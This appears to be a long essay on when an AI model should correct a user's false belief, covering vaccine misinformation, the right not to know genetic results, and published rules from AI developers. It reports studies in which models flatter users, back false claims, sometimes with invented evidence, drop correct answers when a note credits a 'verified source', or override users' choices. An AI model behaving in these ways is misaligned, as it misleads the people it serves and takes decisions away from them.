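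Under the *political criterion*, teachers may present as settled whatever belongs to the public values of a liberal democracy, such as racial equality, and should leave other questions open. It was meant mainly for moral questions. Michael Hand objects that it is based on what the state needs its citizens to accept, when teachers should care about what there is good reason to believe. A related view among political philosophers would limit what schools teach to what all politically reasonable citizens could accept. Tillson (2023), in *On Deciding The Aims and Content of Public Schooling*, argues that this view either has absurd consequences or undermines itself in trying to avoid them. On questions of fact, the closest equivalent to the political criterion would be for an AI to repeat whatever the responsible public body says, which works well except when that body is wrong.

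In 1981 Robert Dearden proposed the *epistemic criterion*, under which a question is controversial if people can hold contrary views on it "without those views being contrary to reason". Hand defended the criterion in "What Should We Teach as Controversial?" (2008), arguing that education should above all teach people to think rationally. A teacher who presents a question as open when the evidence is decisive misleads pupils about what evidence can establish.

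Hand's article has drawn several objections:

- Trevor Cooling, in *The Epistemic Criterion* (2014), objects to using it as the only test of what is controversial.
- Bryan Warnick and Spencer Smith want a middle course, in which teachers give their own view and their reasons but do not press pupils to agree.
- Tillson (2017), in *When to Teach for Belief*, rejects two of Hand's main arguments and defends the criterion only for "momentous propositions".

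Hand still defends the criterion in a recent essay, *Revisited*. The most obvious difficulty with it is that somebody has to judge which views are contrary to reason, and the people who hold those views will rarely accept the judgment.

The epistemic criterion still seems the best of the three for an AI, and it can incorporate what is sensible about the behavioural one. Disagreement among specialists who know the same studies is usually a sign that the evidence isn't decisive, but disagreement among people who haven't seen the studies is very weak evidence of that.

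An assistant may also need less certainty to mention a fact than a school needs to put it on the syllabus. Pupils are children who have to attend, and a teacher who teaches something as settled wants them to believe it. The father is an adult who can read the assistant's correction and ignore it.

### How sure is sure enough?

The certainty that a helper needs depends on what she means to do. Let $p$ be the probability that the person's belief is false. Acting on that assumption brings a gain of $G$ if the belief is false and a loss of $L$ if it turns out to be true. Acting is worthwhile on average if

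$$pG > (1-p)L, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad p > \frac{L}{G+L}$$

Suppose $G$ is 10. If the helper only tells the person, a mistake does little harm, because he can look the matter up and carry on. With $L = 1$, she should speak whenever $p$ is above 1/11, or about 9%. If she overrides him and is wrong, she may do him serious harm. With $L = 90$, she should override him only if $p$ is above 90%.

This explains why a helper can discuss almost any doubtful belief but override very few. Suppose a patient with ME/CFS thinks graded exercise will help her, and the assistant puts the probability that she is wrong at 0.6. That is high enough to justify mentioning NICE's advice, but not nearly high enough to justify replacing the exercise plan she asked for. The formula can't be applied to beliefs about what God wants, because no evidence provides a value for $p$.

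A 9% chance that a belief is false is enough reason for an assistant to raise a doubt, but not to say "that's false". It should say instead that there is some evidence on the other side. The threshold determines whether the assistant should speak, but to be honest, the assistant must also word its doubt to match its confidence.

Passing the higher threshold isn't enough for overriding either. Suppose $p$ is 0.99 in the father's case. Overriding him is then worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 90 = 9. Telling him would be worth about 9.9 if he were certain to listen, so there would be no point in overriding him. But if there is only a three-in-ten chance that he listens, telling him is worth about 3, and overriding seems to win. What the formula leaves out is a cost that he bears even if he is wrong, which is that somebody else has made his decision. If that cost is more than about 6, telling him is still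 better. (His daughter has interests of her own here, which the formula also leaves out.)

### When the official source changes its mind

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, used to state on its page *Autism and Vaccines* that studies had shown no link between the two. On 19 November 2025 the agency rewrote the page to say that the evidence does not justify denying a link, because studies "have not ruled out the possibility" that vaccines given to infants cause autism. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime opponent of vaccines, was health secretary by then. CBS News' *CDC website is changed to include false claim about autism and vaccines* reported that, according to CDC officials, political appointees had made the change without input from the relevant staff.

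Scientific bodies rejected the new wording almost at once. Pharmacy Times' *CDC's Autism Statement Sparks New Concerns Over Vaccine Safety Messaging* (2025) quotes the president of the American Academy of Pediatrics, who cited more than 40 high-quality studies since 1998, covering over 5.6 million people in seven countries, and said there is no link between vaccines and autism. A health department spokesman told the Los Angeles Times (2025) that the authorities had ignored studies supporting a link and that the update reflected "gold standard, evidence-based science".

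The agency changed the page slightly again in July 2026. Disability Scoop's *CDC Faces Renewed Criticism Over Stance On Autism, Vaccines* (2026) explains that the page had kept the heading "Vaccines do not cause autism", with a note attributing this to an agreement with Senator Bill Cassidy. The new note says instead that scientists have not identified the root causes of autism. Helen Tager-Flusberg, who leads a coalition of more than 300 autism researchers, called this "simply false", since much is known about the causes, which are primarily genetic. In early September 2026, the heading, the new note and the statement contradicting the heading were all still on the page.

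The CDC's argument is partly right, because no study can rule out an effect completely. If a study finds that vaccinated children have autism 1.00 times as often as unvaccinated ones, with a margin of error from 0.95 to 1.05, an increase of 2% is still possible, and a larger study would only narrow the range. But studies also can't completely rule out that bread causes an illness, or that any given vaccine does, so if "not ruled out" were enough to withdraw a claim of safety, nobody could call anything safe.

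The CDC's position is better supported when it distinguishes between vaccines. A 2012 review by the Institute of Medicine found the evidence "inadequate to accept or reject" a causal link between autism and the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. For MMR, the agency acknowledges that official reviews report strong evidence of no association, though it criticises the studies behind them. The father is worried about measles vaccination, so even the revised page gives him little support. An assistant can tell him that he is wrong about MMR and admit, if he asks, that researchers have studied some other vaccines less thoroughly.

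The evidence for a link is much weaker. The agency cites a hepatitis B vaccine study that found a threefold risk of parent-reported autism. The study's publisher retracted it in May 2026 over "fundamental methodological flaws", according to NOTUS's *The CDC’s Website Still Cites a Retracted Study Linking Vaccines and Autism*. The September version of the page still described the study without mentioning the retraction. *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes* (Seitz and Armour, 2026) reported in August that Kennedy's own research had yet to produce evidence of a link.

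An AI system that looks things up needs a rule for such cases, and *CLEAR* (2026) proposes one for medical questions. When the model's own knowledge and a trusted local library agree but a newly found source contradicts them, the system accepts the new source only if it addresses the question directly, is credible and relevant, and explicitly supports its conclusion. A system that judged credibility by the agency's name could well accept the revised CDC page, but one that checked what new evidence the agency had found would reject it, because the agency changed its conclusion without a new study to justify the change.

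Researchers have tested how AI models answer questions about vaccines, though apparently not how they handle this conflict. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions* reports that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 rejected all eleven myths, even when the user posed as a convinced believer. Their answers to the believer were harder to read, although believers most need a clear answer. *Assessment of vaccine information accuracy across large language models* (Siebielec and Raciborski, 2026) describes a March 2026 test in which four AI models answered 90 multiple-choice questions. Gemini got 98% right and ChatGPT 86%. The questions came from a government information website, so the scores measure accuracy only if the government's information is correct.

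*When Machines Get It Wrong* (2026), by contrast, compared GPT-4, Claude and Gemini with 178 people in Spain on 28 statements about autism and found that the models endorsed myths significantly more often. GPT-4 is now several generations old, but the result is still a reason not to assume that a model knows better than the person it is correcting.

### What developers and governments ask for

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules on factual disputes. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI told them to take an objective point of view by default. They were to describe significant views fairly, especially those that reliable sources support, and give each view attention in proportion to its support. In an example from a 2024 version, a user insists that the Earth is flat, and the model should state the facts but accept that people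 can believe what they want.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks Claude to give balanced information on contested questions and generally to keep its opinions on hot-button issues to itself. This restraint applies mainly to questions on which informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, as with the shape of the Earth, Claude should say so plainly, even if some people dislike it. The constitution also warns against false balance and says that seeking the truth can mean disagreeing with experts.

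Anthropic's rule is close to the epistemic criterion. OpenAI's is harder to classify, because "support" could mean the number of people who hold a view or the strength of the evidence for it. The reference to reliable sources suggests it means evidence, but applying the rule would then require deciding whether the CDC is still a reliable source.

President Trump's executive order of July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", requires the AI models that the US government buys to be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Under the order, truth-seeking models answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write these principles into their contracts. It also told them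 to obtain documents from the seller, such as a description of the model and an acceptable use policy, and to make sure users can report bad answers.

Neither the order nor the guidance lists which facts are true or gives federal agencies the job of deciding. A model that answers that vaccines do not cause autism therefore seems to comply. But a seller might reasonably worry about the clause on uncertainty, because its customer, the federal government, now describes this question as open. If an agency ends a contract because the seller broke the rules, the order lets the agency charge the seller the cost of removing the model. A cautious company could decide that "some experts disagree" is the safer answer, even if no one in government asked for it.

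### False balance and a single source of truth

That answer would mislead the father. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a study of how models flatter users or agree with them at the expense of accuracy, gives the example of someone who has read that vaccines cause autism and asks for the mechanism. The researchers grade an answer that calls the picture "complex and still debated" as clearly sycophantic, even though it doesn't endorse the claim. Such vagueness can do harm. CIDRAP's *Words matter* describes a study in *Science* that found the CDC's revised wording could discourage people from vaccinating, even though the wording states only that something is possible.

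The opposite worry is that if a billion people put their questions to one company's model, the company settles the facts for all of them. Suppose 100 doctors each have a 5% chance, independently, of being wrong about some treatment. About five will be wrong, and their patients may find out by asking a second doctor. If all the patients instead ask one model with a 5% chance of being wrong, the expected number of bad answers is the same, but either everybody gets one or nobody does, and a second opinion from the same model doesn't help. An error that goes unnoticed for longer does more damage, which raises $L$ and therefore how certain the model must be.

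NICE recommended graded exercise therapy for chronic fatigue syndrome in 2007 and withdrew the recommendation in 2021. For much of that time, patients were saying that the therapy made them worse. An AI model in 2015 that treated official guidance as settled fact would have told a great many of them that they were mistaken.

The two worries mostly concern different responses, so they conflict less than they seem to. False balance is a fault in what an assistant says, and the remedy is to state plainly what the evidence shows. The danger of a single source is greatest when the assistant acts on its view of the facts against the user's wishes, or leaves out its reasons for that view, so nobody can catch a mistake. In the father's case, the assistant can say that MMR does not cause autism, describe the studies, and explain that the CDC's website now suggests otherwise and why most scientists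 disagree, all of which he can check.

Naming only the agency would persuade him, or anyone else, less. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, only 16% of Americans were very confident that the CDC provides trustworthy information about vaccines, and another 36% were somewhat confident. *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump’s CDC on Vaccine Guidance* (Brown, 2026) reports that many pediatricians no longer direct families to the agency, and some now write their own guidance.

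The same approach would have served the ME/CFS patients better in 2015. An assistant could have told them that NICE recommended the therapy, how strong the trials behind the recommendation were, and that many patients reported getting worse. It could have done this without knowing that NICE would later change its recommendation.

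## What if the person would rather not know?

An assistant can explain the evidence on graded exercise to patients who ask about it, because they presumably want to hear it. But some people say in advance that they would rather not know something. Suppose Nadia, who is 30, has a father with Huntington's disease, an incurable brain disease that usually begins in middle age. She thinks she has escaped it because she takes after her mother, and she gives up holidays to pay into a pension she will draw at 65. She once gave blood for a research study and asked the researchers not to tell her the result. The study's doctor knows she carries the gene.

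Nadia saves as a means to a comfortable old age that she will probably not have, so her preference rests on a false belief. When a patient wanted an antibiotic for a cold, informing him was the mildest response that dealt with the mistake, because it left the choice to him. Informing Nadia would override a choice she has already made about what to hear. Nor could she undo it. A patient can leave an unwanted drug in its packet, but Nadia cannot go back to not knowing. (A user who tells an AI assistant not to correct her makes a similar request, usually with less at stake.)

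### A right to ignorance?

The Council of Europe's *Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine* (the Oviedo Convention, 1997) supports Nadia's request. Article 10(2) entitles people to know any information collected about their health, but adds that "the wishes of individuals not to be so informed shall be observed". Article 5(c) of UNESCO's *Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights* (1997) also recognises a right to decide whether to learn the results of a genetic test.

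According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* on the convention, a patient can validly consent to the removal of a cyst without wanting to know what it is. But national law may make exceptions, for example if knowing about a predisposition is the only way to take preventive measures, or if other people are at risk.

The usual defence of the right not to know appeals to autonomy. *The Right to Know* attributes to Roberto Andorno the argument that a doctor who discloses unwanted information takes a decision away from the patient. He considers forcing a diagnosis on patients no less paternalistic than hiding one for their own good, as doctors once did. But he thinks doctors should not presume that patients would rather not know. Patients have to say so, because they normally have a right to be told.

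In *Ignorance, information and autonomy* (2001), John Harris and Kirsty Keywood deny that anyone has a right to ignorance that overrides competing claims, though they don't think doctors must always force the truth on people. They argue that someone who lacks information crucial to her choices cannot govern herself, so autonomy usually favours telling her. Rosamond Rhodes similarly argues that choosing ignorance means choosing "to leave whatever happens to chance". Nadia's pension seems a good example.

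In *The Right Not to Know*, Davies and Savulescu (2020) distinguish decisions *about* information from decisions that *use* it. Someone who understands Huntington's disease and knows that her risk is 50% can make a well-informed decision to refuse the test, even though her later decisions about money or children will be less informed as a result. Nadia isn't yet well informed in this way, because she judges her risk by her resemblance to her mother, which has no bearing on whether she inherited the gene. Without revealing her test result, the doctor can tell her that every child of an affected parent has a 50% risk. Once she accepts that, she may decide to take some of the holidays.

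Davies and Savulescu also argue that autonomy comes in degrees. If it were all or nothing, and people at risk of Huntington's needed to know whether they carry the gene to have it, then nobody at risk was autonomous before the test existed. If only obtainable information counted, a man who refuses the test today would lack autonomy, while a woman at risk in the 1890s had it, although he knows everything she did. They conclude that any duty to be autonomous is a duty to have enough autonomy, not as much as possible.

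Bortolotti (2012), in *The relative importance of undesirable truths*, argues that people who decline a genetic test can still shape their own lives. Taylor, in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, goes further and argues that neither ignorance nor false belief makes a decision less autonomous, although valid consent to treatment requires more than autonomy. Dive (2021), in *From a Right to a Preference*, thinks that not wanting to know is a preference rather than a right, and that doctors should weigh it against other considerations. Even if people do have a right not to know, their wish not to know can rest on a mistake, just as a competent patient has a right to refuse treatment even when the refusal rests on a mistake.

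### How many people choose not to know

In surveys before the Huntington's test became available, more than half of people at risk typically said they would take it. But under 20% of people at risk in the UK ask for it, which *Huntington's disease*, a primer for hospital doctors, attributes mainly to the lack of any treatment that changes the course of the disease. *It's being part of the big picture* gives a range of 15–26%. People who decline also mention fear of a bad result and worry about the effect on their children, according to *Non‐Directiveness and Authenticity in the Predictive Genetic Clinic*.

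Most people also say they would not want to know about other misfortunes. In *Cassandra's Regret* (2017), Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero surveyed representative samples of 1,016 adults in Germany and 1,002 in Spain. Among the Germans, 87.7% would not want to know when they will die, 89.5% would not want to know when their partner will die, and 86.5% would not want to know, if they had just married, whether the marriage would end in divorce. Many people would turn down happier news too. The British Psychological Society's *Heads in the sand* reports that a third would not want to know the sex of their unborn child, and three-quarters would not want to know the result of a football match they were watching. But nobody can tell people the date of their death, and the Huntington's surveys show that people are poor at predicting what they will do when a real test becomes available.

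Ralph Hertwig and Christoph Engel (2016) call the choice not to know *deliberate ignorance* and distinguish six purposes it can serve. The examples and beliefs in the table are illustrations.

| Purpose | Example | A belief it may rest on |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding distress or regret | Declining the Huntington's test | Bad news would ruin my life |
| Keeping suspense or surprise | Not asking for the baby's sex | I would enjoy the birth less if I knew |
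| Performing better | Not looking at a rival's times before a race | They would discourage me |
| Gaining a strategic advantage | A banker who doesn't ask about risks | Nobody can blame me for what I didn't know |
| Being fair | Marking exams without seeing the names | The names would sway me |
| Saving attention | Ignoring most of the news | Little of it matters to me |

The beliefs in the last column are all factual, and any of them could be false. For example, a court may blame the banker for not asking.

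### Forecasts of distress

The mathematician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information cannot, on average, make a rational person's decisions worse, since she can always decide as she would have done without it. But the proof leaves out how the news feels. Suppose Nadia accepts that her risk is 50%. Compared with not knowing, she rates good news at +40 and bad news at −80. Taking the test is then worth

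$$0.5 \times 40 - 0.5 \times 80 = -20$$

and she declines. If bad news would really cost her only 20, the test is worth 0.5 × 40 − 0.5 × 20 = 10, and her wish not to know is a mistake about means, much like wanting an antibiotic for a cold.

Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero think people choose whichever option avoids the largest regret they can foresee, however unlikely it is. Nadia would then refuse the test because 80 is more than 40. She would refuse even if her chance of bad news were only 5%, although the test would then be worth 0.95 × 40 − 0.05 × 80 = 34 on average. If the theory is right, overestimating the distress of bad news can by itself make someone refuse a test that is very likely to bring good news.

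There is some evidence that people overestimate how much bad news will distress them. Elaine Sieff, Robyn Dawes and George Loewenstein (1999) asked people who were having an HIV test to predict how they would feel roughly five weeks after a positive result. They expected to be more distressed than people who had recently received a positive result were. But these were different groups of people, because hardly anyone in the first group tested positive.

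In the best-known study of people who took the Huntington's test, Sandi Wiggins, Michael Hayden and colleagues (1992) followed 135 people in Canada for a year. The 58 who received good news became less distressed. The 37 who received bad news were no more distressed or depressed than before the test, and by the end of the year they were less depressed than the 40 who were still uncertain. Serious harm is rare. In a worldwide survey of testing centres, Elisabeth Almqvist and colleagues (1999) found that 44 of 4,527 people tested, about 1%, had killed themselves, attempted suicide or entered a psychiatric hospital. All five who killed themselves already had symptoms of the disease.

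The people in these studies had chosen to be tested, usually after counselling, so the results don't show that Nadia would cope. Those who expected to take bad news badly may have stayed away, and they may have been right. *Maintaining psychological well‐being when living at risk of Huntington's disease* notes that researchers have largely ignored people who decline testing. A counsellor can truthfully tell Nadia that most people who choose the test cope with the result, but not that she would.

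It is also becoming less certain that nothing can be done. *Huntington's disease clinical trials update* (2025) reports that a high dose of the gene therapy AMT-130 slowed the disease by 75% over three years. The result comes from only 12 patients, whom the researchers compared with similar untreated people from another study. These patients already had symptoms, so the result doesn't show that a test now would help Nadia, but she may want to hear about it before deciding.

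A counsellor could also ask Nadia, "If you thought you would feel much the same in a year as you do now, would you still rather not know?" Some people would answer yes for good reasons. Davies and Savulescu describe a woman who badly wants children and correctly expects that she would feel unable to have them after a bad result. Others may prefer to live in hope, and better statistics about distress would not change that.

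### Why the doctor cannot just show her

The counsellor can correct a forecast about how most people feel. But to show Nadia that *she* is better off knowing, the doctor may have to tell her the result, which she asked him not to do. If she is glad afterwards, her forecast was wrong, but he has still taken the risk for her, and he could not have taken the news back if she had not been glad.

Suppose instead that Nadia doesn't carry the gene. She would almost certainly be delighted to hear it, so keeping quiet seems cruel. But if doctors always passed on good news, everyone who heard nothing would know they had the gene. A doctor who wants to respect the wishes of people with bad news therefore has to keep good news from others who asked not to know.

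Davies and Savulescu think Mill's case for seizing the man on the unsafe bridge relies on a safe guess that he would rather be seized than fall into the river. We can't safely make such a guess about Nadia. They also imagine a traveller who knows the bridge is unsafe and meets an engineer who knows whether it will hold his weight. It would be bizarre for him to refuse to hear the answer unless he would cross either way, for instance because he doesn't value his life without the person waiting on the other side. Likewise, Nadia's refusal makes most sense if she would live much the same way whatever the result. If her pension depends on the result, she has more to lose by not asking.

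### Asking without telling

If the doctor asks Nadia whether she wants to hear about a particular risk, the question itself can suggest that she faces it. As Davies and Savulescu put it, "the asking does the telling". Suppose 1 person in 1,000 carries a dangerous gene, and doctors ask every carrier, along with 1% of other people, whether they want to know about it. Among 100,000 people, they ask 100 carriers and 999 others, so a person who is asked has about a 1 in 11 chance of having the gene, rather than 1 in 1,000. If doctors ask everyone, people learn nothing about their own risk from being asked.

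It is therefore better to ask before anyone has a result, and about categories such as treatable and untreatable diseases. When James Watson, who co-discovered DNA's structure, had his genome sequenced, he asked not to learn whether he had a gene variant linked to Alzheimer's disease. Geneticists later pointed out that anyone could have inferred the answer from the DNA around the gap in the published version. Refusing a category can reveal a result in a similar way. Davies and Savulescu note that if a patient with symptoms agrees to hear any diagnosis except one, she can infer that diagnosis when her doctor tells her nothing.

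A doctor who finds something that nobody asked about in advance might say only that the tests have shown something of interest. This lets the patient choose whether to hear more, but it may frighten her more than the facts would. Davies and Savulescu also think that a patient who then refuses to hear more has not made even a minimally informed decision, since she does not know what she is refusing. The doctor should at least tell her what kind of problem it is and whether anything can be done about it.

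Berkman would return the most valuable genetic findings by default, without asking people whether they want them. In 2013 the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics similarly recommended that laboratories sequencing a patient's genome check 56 genes linked to serious, mostly preventable or treatable conditions and report any dangerous mutations, whatever the patient preferred. A year later it decided that patients should be able to opt out beforehand. The later rule seems better. Most people would want to know about a cancer risk that surgery can reduce, so a doctor can reasonably tell anyone who has expressed no wish. But a soft paternalist has no grounds for telling someone who opted out and understood what she was declining.

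### When other people are at risk

Nadia's request has less force if her ignorance endangers someone else. If she had an infection she could pass on, her doctor could tell her about it to protect other people, and the Oviedo Convention allows the law to make exceptions for such cases. Unlike an infection, a gene can pass from her only to her children, but relatives may still need the information for their own decisions.

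In 2009, doctors found that a man detained in a psychiatric hospital for killing his wife had Huntington's disease. His daughter was pregnant, and he refused to let them tell her. She learned of the diagnosis by accident after her baby was born, and later tested positive herself. She sued, saying that she would have ended the pregnancy if she had known. In *ABC v St George's* (2020), the English High Court held that the NHS trust treating her father, which had also involved her in family therapy, owed her a duty to weigh her interest in knowing against his interest in confidentiality. But she lost, because the judge found that keeping silent was professionally defensible and that she would probably have continued the pregnancy anyway.

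Davies and Savulescu write that patients rarely have to learn medical information "now or never". The daughter in *ABC* did, because she was pregnant and could only decide about an abortion before the birth. Her father wanted the secret kept, but she had not refused the information herself, and the doctors could hardly have asked whether she wanted to know about a hereditary disease without alarming her. When a relative has an urgent decision to make and has never asked not to be told, the case for telling her is much stronger than the case for telling Nadia.

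Relatives can also learn the truth from each other. If Nadia one day has a grown-up daughter who takes the test, a positive result would almost certainly mean that Nadia has the gene too. As Davies and Savulescu understand it, Nadia's right not to know binds her doctors but not her family, so her daughter may take the test without her permission. She might first ask whether Nadia wants to hear the result.

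## What should an AI assistant do with a request built on a false belief?

Nadia's doctor keeps quiet about her mistake because she asked him to, but AI assistants often don't point out a user's mistake even when nobody has asked them not to. A *false presupposition* is an untrue assumption built into a question or request, as when someone asks which antibiotic works best on a cold. *Sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy, is one reason such assumptions go unchallenged. A model may also fail to detect the mistake, or rely on the wrong source about it.

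### What assistants do now

In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested whether 25 language models volunteer corrections. A simulated user pasted in a paragraph on a well-established topic, containing exactly one false statement, and asked for nothing. Another model marked each reply out of ten, and the average mark over 500 such paragraphs was 39.6% of the maximum. Models from xAI did best, with 50.6%. Other developers' models typically didn't mention the false statement, but didn't repeat it as true either.

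This test is a little harsh. Someone who pastes in a paragraph about Marie Curie may not care about a wrong date. It would be more worrying if the assistant also failed to mention an error that the user was about to act on.

The benchmark also tests for the opposite fault, steering people away from unusual ends. One simulated user will buy only hexagonal furniture, whatever it costs. Another believes in never going more than five miles from a childhood home, and asks what to do about a dream job offer 1,200 miles away. These users have made no factual mistake, but the models often pushed them towards the conventional choice. The average score was 42.1%. Anthropic's models, which did best across the whole benchmark, did worst here, with 25.1%. xAI's models scored above average on both tests, so a model can do fairly well at correcting facts and still leave people's ends alone.

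How the user phrases a mistake also matters. For *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) turned about 13,000 claims into requests at five levels of insistence. The examples in the table are illustrations.

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Neutral | Do antibiotics cure colds? |
| Mild | I've heard that antibiotics cure colds. Is that right? |
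| Unequivocal | Which studies show that antibiotics cure colds? |
| Writing request | Write an article on how antibiotics cure colds. |
| Writing demand | Write an article proving that antibiotics cure colds, and cite the medical evidence. |

The study focused mainly on reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Across five levels of how sure the user sounded, these models failed to challenge between 26% and 42% of the false claims, depending on the model. At the most insistent level, the range was 37% to 70%. Reasoning raised overall accuracy by only 2 to 11 percentage points. Most of the claims came from a game that rewarded players for writing tricky ones, so everyday mistakes may be easier to catch. But this doesn't explain why the models failed to challenge the same claim more often when the user sounded surer of it.

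Sathyanathan and colleagues also read 240 answers in which two of the models had supported a false claim. In 57% of them, the model had expressed doubt in its reasoning before supporting the claim. In 43%, it had used evidence selectively or misrepresented it. About 12% of the answers contained invented evidence, nearly always when the user had asked for a piece of writing.

An earlier experiment shows that a model can comply with a request even when it has the information to recognize the error behind it. In *When helpfulness backfires*, published in npj Digital Medicine in 2025, Shan Chen and colleagues asked five models to write advice based on absurd claims, such as telling people that Tylenol has new side effects and that they should take acetaminophen instead. Tylenol and acetaminophen are the same drug, and the models could match such names almost perfectly. The GPT models complied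 every time, and the Llama model that complied least often still did so in 42% of cases. When the researchers told the models that they could refuse and prompted them to recall the facts about the drug first, GPT-4 and GPT-4o refused and gave the right reason in 94% of cases. These models are now old, but the results suggest that giving a model permission to object sometimes matters more than giving it information.

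### Correcting too much

Models can also be so quick to correct a false belief that they fail to acknowledge that the user holds it. Mirac Suzgun and colleagues (2025) gave 24 models questions of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", where X was sometimes false. The right answer is yes, but models often replied that X is untrue or that they couldn't confirm the belief. GPT-4o's accuracy was 98.2% when the belief was true and 64.4% when it was false. Newer models were right 95% of the time about a third person's false beliefs and 62.6% of the time about the user's own.

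If a patient thinks antibiotics kill viruses, telling him they don't is usually more useful than confirming that he thinks they do. Still, an assistant that takes notes for a doctor has to record what the patient believes. It also has to understand his belief to explain what is wrong with it.

Many methods for catching false assumptions have a model list what a question assumes, check each assumption, and only then answer. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, found that methods which did better on questions with false assumptions tended to do worse on ordinary ones. Checking was the weak step, because models tended to reject whatever they couldn't confirm. With web search, Gemini 3 Flash rejected 94% of the false assumptions behind a set of simple factual questions, but also 24% of the true ones. On questions about cancer,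 it rejected 96% of the false assumptions and 69% of the true ones.

This matters because most questions contain no mistake. In a sample of 100 real questions to chatbots, Wang and colleagues found a false assumption in about 13. Suppose a model gets 1,000 questions, each with one assumption, and 130 of the assumptions are false. At the error rates for simple factual questions, it would correct

$$0.94 \times 130 \approx 122$$

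real mistakes, and it would also "correct"

$$0.24 \times 870 \approx 209$$

assumptions that were true. Only 37% of its corrections would be right. At the error rates for the cancer questions, the figure falls to about 17%. Users would soon learn to ignore it, including when it was right. With a realistic mix of questions, Wang and colleagues got the best overall results by simply having the model answer.

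A stronger model with better sources should check facts more accurately than Gemini 3 Flash. But instructing a model to look harder for mistakes won't help if it can't distinguish false assumptions from true ones.

The source of a false claim also affects how readily a model accepts it. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) took trivia questions that eight models had answered correctly and added a note endorsing a wrong answer. When the note attributed the answer to "the verified source", seven models abandoned between 45% and 88% of their correct answers. The same wrong answer had less effect on most of the models when it came from a user who claimed to be an expert, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted it from either source.

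Kumar and Chopra then looked inside some of the models for patterns of activity associated with pressure from users and from sources. In Qwen3.5, removing the pattern for sources cut agreement with a wrong source by about 70 percentage points and with a wrong user by only 17. Removing the pattern for users cut agreement with a wrong user by 42 points and with a wrong source by 11. So training a model not to flatter users may leave it just as likely to believe an inaccurate web page. The father who wants a vaccine exemption for his daughter may quote an official page to support his belief. An assistant that has learned to disagree with him might still accept the page's claim, or might find the page in its own search and use it to "correct" a user who was right.

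### What developers ask for

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company argues that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The new version puts faithfulness to human intent first among five values. Another is human agency, which *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

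When a user has made a mistake, serving their intent can conflict with leaving the choice to them, since the quickest way to serve it may be to choose for them. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's view that a model that takes instructions only literally is least useful where people most need it, in situations they didn't foresee. But a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants replaces their judgement with its own. OpenAI therefore tells its models to consider how a user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think again, and to raise such points when appropriate. The models should not treat a forecast of someone's eventual choice as "a decision the user has already made".

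In the antibiotic case, a model may predict what the patient would want if he knew the facts and use that prediction to decide what to tell him, but it must not act as though he had already changed his mind.

Anthropic reaches a similar position by a different route. Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude’s Constitution*, list five things for Claude to attend to when someone gives it a task:

- *Immediate desires*: what the person is asking for, which Claude should interpret "neither too literally nor too liberally".
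- *Final goals*: the purpose behind the request. Someone who wants a bug fixed probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs, though not necessarily fix them.
- *Background desiderata*: standards that the person takes for granted, such as staying in the same programming language.
- *Autonomy*: the user's right to decide matters within their own life and purview. If Claude disagrees with how a user wants a bug fixed, it can say so but should try to fix it their way.
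- *Wellbeing*: the user's long-term flourishing, which Claude should care about without being paternalistic.

A false belief about means separates a user's immediate desire from his final goal. A patient who wrongly believes an antibiotic will cure him wants the antibiotic, but his final goal is to get well. Askell and Carlsmith tell Claude not to assume too much about what users "really" want, and to ask if a request is genuinely ambiguous. They also count unnecessary questions and excessive warnings as faults, so Claude has to judge which mistakes are worth mentioning.

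Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's position is sound but its new examples don't teach it. Many of them have "overdetermined answers", meaning that several principles support the same answer, so a model can get them right without learning what to do when the principles conflict. One example in the Spec is a user who might later regret sending an angry email. Hardly anyone would object if an assistant suggested waiting until morning. It would be more instructive to say what the assistant should do if the user is angry about something that didn't happen, has scheduled the email for six, and is now on a plane.

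OpenAI's rule doesn't give a clear answer in that situation. The assistant can't raise the point with the user, and it isn't allowed to treat its prediction as the user's decision. But letting the email go out also relies on predicting that the user would still want to send it.

Published rules also do not fully predict how a model will behave. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers on more than 100 statements from such documents and found that the models did not follow them consistently.

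### Follow the request, serve the aim, or inform

An assistant could simply do what people ask, do what would achieve their aim, or tell them about the mistake and then follow their decision. The table shows how each policy applies to four cases. Ruth is the woman who wrongly believes that her diet protects her from cancer.

| The user's request | Follow the request | Serve the aim | Inform, then follow the decision |
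|---|---|---|---|
| "Which antibiotic is best for my cold?" | Names one | Recommends rest and a painkiller | Says that none will help, and asks what the user wants to do |
| "Delete this file, it's a duplicate." (It isn't.) | Deletes it | Keeps it | Says that the files differ, and waits |
| Ruth wants a letter telling her friends that the diet makes cancer screening unnecessary. | Writes it | Writes a letter that recommends screening | Explains the mistake, and writes the letter if she insists |
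| "Help me with this, and don't correct me." | Helps and says nothing | Corrects the plan without comment | Cannot inform the user without ignoring the request |

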